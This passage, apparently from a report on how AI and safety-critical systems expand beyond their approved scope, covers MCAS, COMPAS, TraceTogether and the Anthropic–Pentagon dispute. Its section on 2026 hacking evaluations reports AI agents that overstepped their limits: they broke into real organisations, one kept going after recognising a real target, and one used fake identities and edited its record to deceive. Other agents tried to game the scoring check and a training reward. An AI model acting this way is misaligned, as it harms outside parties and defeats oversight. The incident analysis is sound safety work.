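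The 5 ms to spare is easily lost. If switching between tasks takes 6 ms, the worst case rises to 51 ms. The two tasks may also compete for memory, even when they take turns on the processor. For instance, the map job may push the check's data out of fast storage. If that stretches the check from 20 to 28 ms, the worst case becomes 53 ms. A developer therefore has to time the primary task with the auxiliary one running, because a measurement on an otherwise idle machine will underestimate the worst case.

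The longest stretch of work that cannot be interrupted is harder to find in AI software. Graphics processors, which run most large models, often finish one batch of calculations before starting another program's work. When a language model writes, it can be stopped between tokens because it produces them one at a time. Reading a long prompt can occupy the processor for much longer unless the developer splits the prompt into parts.

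The same reasoning applies to the hospital's scan queue, where the delays that matter are minutes rather than milliseconds. Suppose ten report drafts, each taking 90 seconds, are ahead of a new scan. If the server works in order of arrival, the detector starts 15 minutes late. In the radiology worklist study described earlier, the median wait for flagged emergency scans was only two minutes shorter than for unflagged ones, so a 15-minute delay would cancel the benefit of the flag. If detection has priority, the scan waits at most 90 seconds.

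### What functions share when they share a model

Schedules and separate memory can't fully isolate two functions that share a model. Retraining the model to write better reports also changes the weights it uses to find bleeds, so the vendor has to repeat the detection tests after every improvement to the drafts or keep a frozen copy of the model for detection.

The two functions also tend to make the same mistakes. A hospital might hope that a draft report would catch a bleed that the detector missed. If each function misses a share m of bleeds, then

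share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10%, two independent systems would both miss 10 of every 1,000 bleeds. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss 55. If the draft simply repeats the detector's finding, they both miss 100, and the draft has added no protection at all.

Functions also compete for the radiologist's attention, even when they run on separate models and machines. An experiment with mammograms suggests that a wrong draft could also mislead the radiologist. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was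 wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 30% of the rest were wrong. Still, even the very experienced radiologists' ratings were far from independent of the suggestions.

Too many messages can cause *alert fatigue*, in which people stop responding. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. The clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a visit. If that rate held, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Visits with many reminders may also have been more complicated, so the reminders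 might not explain the whole drop.

If the hospital in the Danish study described earlier had added a scheduling function that messaged the radiologist for every fifth scan, the radiologist would have been interrupted about 427 times instead of 258. The share of interruptions that pointed to a real bleed would have fallen from 21% to 13%, with no change in the detector's accuracy. A hospital could avoid this by putting the scheduling messages in a list for the radiologist to read later.

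### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of a secondary function expanding beyond what its safety assessment covered does not involve AI. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing described MCAS as an extension of the existing speed trim system.

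According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the original MCAS acted only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The chair of JATR, a team of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, wrote in its review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

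Boeing reassessed the hazard after this change. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that pilots tried the new version in a simulator and that Boeing kept its rating of "major", two steps below "catastrophic". But the simulation only made the stabiliser move by itself. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor, which in flight would also shake the pilot's control column and set off speed and altitude warnings.

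The assessment also assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, according to JATR. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would travel about 1.1 degrees in that time and take about nine seconds to travel the full 2.5 degrees. JATR found no studies that supported the official guidance on reaction times, and a NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer ones. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never gave that finding to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

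In October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors at a time, and it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar fault. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's assumption about pilots had some basis. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But the design relied on every crew working out that response while several alarms were going off. According to the NTSB, the Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched off the electric trim, but the plane was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that they later switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS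 pushed the nose down again.

MCAS was not subordinate to the pilots. If they corrected it with their trim switches while the sensor still read high, it waited five seconds and acted again. It also kept running when the two sensors gave conflicting readings. Boeing had already built a more subordinate version for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, acted once per activation, had limited power and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as separate safety issues on the 737 MAX.

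The change to MCAS falls somewhere between planned expansion and scope creep, because Boeing's managers reviewed and approved it but the regulator had incomplete information. JATR found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or some of its safety documents to describe the low-speed role. The House committee found notes from 2013 in which Boeing employees planned to present MCAS externally as an addition to speed trim, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". On the morning that managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

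Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the wider role many times and that FAA staff had seen the expanded MCAS in test flights. The committee's account comes from one political side, because its majority staff wrote the report (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). But JATR, which included FAA members, also found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments.

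A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in Boeing's submissions but no breach of the rules. JATR likewise concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for certifying changes to an existing aircraft, but that the process did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes. A hospital could make the same mistake if it assessed the detector, the drafts and the scheduling messages separately and never tested them together on a busy shift.

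### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Safety work can also lose out when a company divides computing power among its teams. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, announced their departures in May 2024, and the company then disbanded the team.

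Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Most of the sources said the problem worsened after Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said the problem had existed from the start. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

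In a letter to US senators later in 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for a single team, and that it was still honouring the commitment. The original announcement partly supports the first claim. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems, and described the team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting all safety work towards the 20% would therefore go beyond the original wording.

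The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, of which OpenAI pledged 20. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the pledge would be 1.3% of that total.

The pledge also had no timetable. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect an equal amount of compute each year or very little until the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could technically keep the promise by doing most of the work at the end, three years after it closed the team that was supposed to lead it. An aircraft's partition schedule doesn't allow that delay, because it fixes which program gets the processor, and for how long, in every cycle. A similar pledge would name the eligible projects, set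 a minimum amount for each quarter, and let someone outside the company check the figures.

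## AI agents that acted outside their assigned task

An agent can act outside its assigned task without anyone asking it to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents taking a hacking test had attacked or tried to deceive real organisations or people. All three concluded that the agents had done so to pass the test.

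Several failures can lead an AI agent to act outside its assigned task. Suppose a hospital tells its scan assistant to clear the backlog in the emergency queue, and the assistant also starts reordering outpatient scans. The hospital may never have told it to leave those scans alone (unstated scope). The hospital may have stated that limit but given the assistant a login that opens every queue (stated but unenforced scope). It may have installed software to block the other queues but set it up wrongly (misconfigured enforcement). Or the assistant may have recognised the limit and crossed it anyway to clear the backlog (knowing violation).

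Investigators judge what an agent "knew" from its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes as it works. If the agent mentions a limit there and then crosses it, they have evidence that it did so knowingly. The other three failures are mistakes by the people who set the limit, and one incident can involve several failures.

### The UK institute's hacking tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

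Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents found and used.

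AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI is now adding stricter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

This was mainly a failure to state the scope. It is unclear whether it was also a knowing violation. The agent edited the record, which suggests that it recognised a problem, but AISI could not establish when it understood that its targets were real. Errors in some prompts led agents to conclude wrongly that they could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. These errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct prompts. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports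 that AISI considered the Mythos sequence its clearest example yet of an agent engaging, without a specific request, in sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Four affected the same organisation, and the other two each affected a different one.

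The models had to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's network. Their prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where they could look. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

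| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
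| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to a knowing violation, but no instruction had put real companies off limits, and in two of its four runs the model reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Anthropic considers Mythos 5's conduct less than ideal, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

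Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. The company promised to monitor its tests more closely and check vendors more strictly, and was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. This is plausible for the runs in which a model mistook real systems for simulated ones, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real system. A mistaken belief that there was no internet also does not easily explain what Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests, which were designed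 to include internet access.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was much larger, and there is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. In July, the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions allowed the agent to use only that flaw. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

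METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

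Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about activity on its own systems, and it connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt that system and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

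At least some of the agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face crossed a limit they had recognised. One agent's reasoning read, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and one agent identified the attack as malicious and declined to take part. These findings contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July, before METR's investigation, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. METR checked for this understanding in only 10 to 30 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote, so it is unclear how many agents knowingly crossed the limit.

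One of the limits was also stated but not enforced. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaw, but they expected the scoring software to check their transcripts and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up that check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

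OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scoring or access to its code, and roughly 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

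After the discovery, OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also restricted network access and extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to more of its training and tests. The company claims this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### OpenAI's explanation and the independent review

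OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The unsolved tasks were therefore heavily overrepresented:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

In other words, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

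Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the research model's training runs. That model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

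This explanation fits the agents' persistence, but OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" is harder to accept. The company's own timeline shows agents leaving each other messages starting in May, and an agent in AISI's tests also publicly offered to collaborate with others. METR could not determine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern because that question was outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

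METR had other constraints too. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model. METR gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information from the report, but says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR warns that the model often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and that the investigators might not have noticed if it had lied. The passages that people read themselves are therefore better evidence than the percentages from the model's analysis.

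### Why the counts don't give a rate for ordinary use

Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the number of affected runs is more informative than the total number of actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in one run, so the other nine affected runs must have involved Mythos 5. The intervals below use Wilson's method, as in the earlier table of Anthropic's access tiers.

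| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |

As in that table, the true uncertainty is probably wider, because the runs were not fully independent. Some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left for them.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12, whereas Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. Both sets of tests involved Mythos 5, so this roughly 1,900-fold gap is weak evidence of a difference between models. AISI's agents all had open internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained it. The two organisations also counted different kinds of behaviour.

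The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack also depends on which agents are counted. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the roughly 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

The testers chose difficult hacking tasks and switched off safeguards that customers normally have, so these figures don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The incidents do show that current agents can behave this way, sometimes after recognising that they have gone beyond their task. A scan assistant that can only read scans, set priorities and notify a radiologist has far fewer ways to cause harm.

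In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the test. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk depends on the original rate. If agents originally did this in one task in 100, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 cases per million tasks.

Some customers, such as those in Anthropic's Red Team tier, work in conditions closer to these tests than ordinary users do. An approved security firm that gives an agent a difficult target and open internet access would have to provide much of the missing protection itself, starting with a written list of the systems the agent may attack.

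## Why secondary uses expand

A system can also outgrow its purpose because people keep finding more uses for it. This is scope creep, which writers on data systems call *function creep*, mostly as a complaint. In 2021 Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, tried to specify what they were objecting to.

### Koops's account of function creep

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines the term as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, when that change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which depends on people's judgement as well as on the technology. The change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of job, and imperceptible if people don't notice the change as it happens. They can then fairly contest it, since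 they had no chance to earlier.

Ordinary innovation can change a system as much as function creep does, but it happens openly. When Aidoc announced its new clearances for body scans, doctors and rivals knew the product and the date, so they could object. Because this definition depends on whether a change is noticed, a harmful use that a company advertises isn't creep, though a useful one introduced unnoticed might be.

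Gradual change escapes debate because, as Koops puts it, it looks linear when it is not. Suppose a hospital runs its bleed detector on emergency scans, then on inpatient scans, then on scans taken at night. Each step looks like the same job on more scans. But at night the only radiologist is at home, and opens flagged scans immediately and the rest in the morning. An unflagged scan used to wait a few minutes longer than a flagged one, but at night it waits eight hours. Nobody asked whether software should decide which patients wait overnight. A critic who calls this "creep" is claiming that the software now does a different kind of job, and is asking for the debate that never happened.

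In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz objects that this treats creep as an exception. He argues that developers build systems such as face recognition to be repurposed, so creep is how any algorithmic system normally operates. He also thinks the belief in control by design is part of the problem. His main example is the World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid. When the programme announced a partnership with the American data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

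The workers' fear was reasonable, but the system had not been put to a new use. If the definition of creep included this case, almost any controversial partnership would count. Kornweitz's argument is more convincing for general-purpose models than for a detector that accepts only CT scans.

### Six causes of expansion

Most of the cost of a system comes before its first use. Suppose the hospital spent 1,000 hours buying, connecting and testing its detector. Adding outpatient scans takes two hours in a settings menu, while testing the detector on outpatients would take another 300. If b is the benefit to the department, s the cost of switching on the new use and h the expected harm to patients, then

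the department gains if b > s, but the new use is worthwhile only if b > s + h

The two conditions differ whenever the harm falls on someone outside the department or nobody has measured it. An online entry titled *function creep* makes the similar point that money and efficiency often favour new functions and override ethical concerns.

A second cause is that general-purpose models come with abilities the buyer never asked for. A hospital that licenses a chat assistant to explain alerts also gets software that can draft discharge letters.

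Users then find these abilities for themselves. If 500 staff each have a 1% chance of trying a new use in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Most attempts will be harmless and many will fail. Uses that save time spread among colleagues, and managers may hear of them only once people depend on them.

Customers and competitors exert pressure as well. A vendor that refuses a profitable use may lose the contract to one that accepts it.

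Emergencies justify exceptions that would otherwise face resistance. Kornweitz mentions that employers could repurpose workplace access-control systems during the pandemic to check workers for face masks and distancing. Such exceptions can outlast the emergency, like the scan assistant's forgotten permissions.

The sixth cause is that people compare each step with the last one instead of with the original approval. If a reviewer accepts any extension of 5%, then after n extensions

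use = approved use × 1.05^n

If each reviewer accepts a 5% increase over the previous level, ten extensions leave use 63% above the original approval. A reviewer who allowed at most 10% above the original approval would reject the second extension, which brings the total increase to 10.25%. The reviewers of MCAS found a similar weakness in aircraft certification.

Safety can deteriorate faster than the volume of use suggests. In the earlier invented example, about 67% of the detector's alerts were correct among emergency patients. Suppose each extension moves the detector to a group in which bleeds are 20% less common than in the previous one. After one extension, 61% of alerts are correct, a drop that few radiologists would notice. After ten extensions, only 16% of alerts are correct.

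### TraceTogether in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether, a Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, in March 2020. It used no AI, but it is a well-documented case of a promised limit on data use that did not hold. Phones, and later tokens, recorded other devices nearby and kept the encrypted records for 25 days. If a user caught the virus, health officials could use the records to find people who had been near that user. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, assured the public that the data was purely for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had joined.

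On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code let them order anyone to hand over data, and it made no exception for TraceTogether. Balakrishnan said the next day that he had not been thinking of the Code when he gave his assurance. The police had already used the power once to obtain TraceTogether data, in a murder case.

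After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, rape and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison.

The government had a serious argument for giving police access to TraceTogether data. Investigators can already obtain phone and bank records, and a murder victim's family would find it hard to accept that police had ignored similar evidence. But people had joined TraceTogether relying on a promise that their data would not be used this way, which phone companies and banks never made. Police access could also lead people to leave their phones at home, and contact tracing would then stop working.

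Two things help to explain this case: using the records took little extra effort because they already existed, and the pandemic emergency had persuaded people to create them. The habit of judging each new use against the previous one doesn't explain it, because the police power had applied from the first day and the minister's promise was simply wrong. The 2021 law narrowed the system's purpose compared with the Code, which was much less strict, but widened it compared with the government's position in June 2020, which had ruled out something the law authorised.

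### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole. Wisconsin officials began to include the scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reports that Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, testified in a Wisconsin case in 2013 that he had not designed the tool for sentencing. He had wanted to stay away from the courts, but said he gradually softened as he realised how many decisions they make. The defendant, Paul Zilly, had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high scores and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months and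 said he would probably have given that in the first place without COMPAS, which suggests that this untested use of the score had added six months.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and to driving a car without the owner's consent, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, that the score described groups instead of him, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

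The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence, and that including sex as a factor made the predictions more accurate. But it restricted the new use by barring judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may still consider a score when deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community, provided that it is not the deciding factor.

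The court also required written warnings with each score. These warnings must tell judges, among other things, that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities, and that its makers had developed it for decisions after sentencing.

The ruling improved an informal practice by giving it stated limits. It is also reasonable to let judges see a score, because they have always guessed at the risk of reoffending and a low score can keep someone out of prison. But a judge has to read the score and then ignore it when choosing the length of the sentence. The mammogram experiment described earlier, in which even very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions, gives little reason to expect that people can do this reliably.

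COMPAS fits Koops's definition better than TraceTogether does. The score, the software and the form stayed the same while the consequences of an error grew. A wrong "high risk" score may send an offender to a course he doesn't need when it is used to plan treatment, but it can send him to prison when it is used in sentencing. Officials and judges were mostly responsible for expanding the tool's use, and its creator later came to accept this.

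### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was highly visible and shows how a large customer can press for a wider purpose.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms of use were looser for military users than for the public, and permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

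In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a legal category that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

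The Pentagon's central argument is about who has authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, an under secretary, said that the company had offered to consider exceptions, but that the military would have had to call it in real time to get one. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier makes operations uncertain when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also says it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

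Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" is a weak limit. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The disagreement is about who should judge whether a tool is fit for a use. Voters can remove a president but have no such power over a company, which favours the Pentagon. But a law that permits a use is not evidence that a model can carry it out safely, and the developer's tests are important evidence on that question. If the Pentagon really has no plans for the two uses, the exclusions would have done little to restrict it or to protect anyone, at least until its plans changed.

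Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

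On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a second law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as requiring only a reasonable concern that the product might fail the military when needed, not hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it required malice. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority attributed the designation to the refused contract term, not to Anthropic's public advocacy.

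The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Judge Lin viewed these events differently. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had raised a question about an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

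The second designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and so does Judge Lin's injunction against the first. In September, Vincent reported that the Pentagon was close to removing Claude from its classified work (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published two days later, expected the court to agree to a rehearing. Other parts of the government can still get Anthropic's models. By 1 December, Glasswing had expanded to verified public-sector cyber teams, according to unwire.hk's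 *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

The Pentagon clearly put pressure on Anthropic, but the evidence on competition is mixed. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that OpenAI made a deal within hours of the government's action. Yet OpenAI says its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Refusing may also have brought Anthropic customers. An April court order, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that their app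 had risen to second place in the app store.

### When companies rewrite their own limits

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. That day, OpenAI removed the phrase but still prohibited using its services to harm people or develop weapons. The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether the company could do work it considered beneficial, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to improve systems that counter drones.

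Google's limit dated from 2018, when employees protested against its work on software that analysed military drone footage. The company then published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights.

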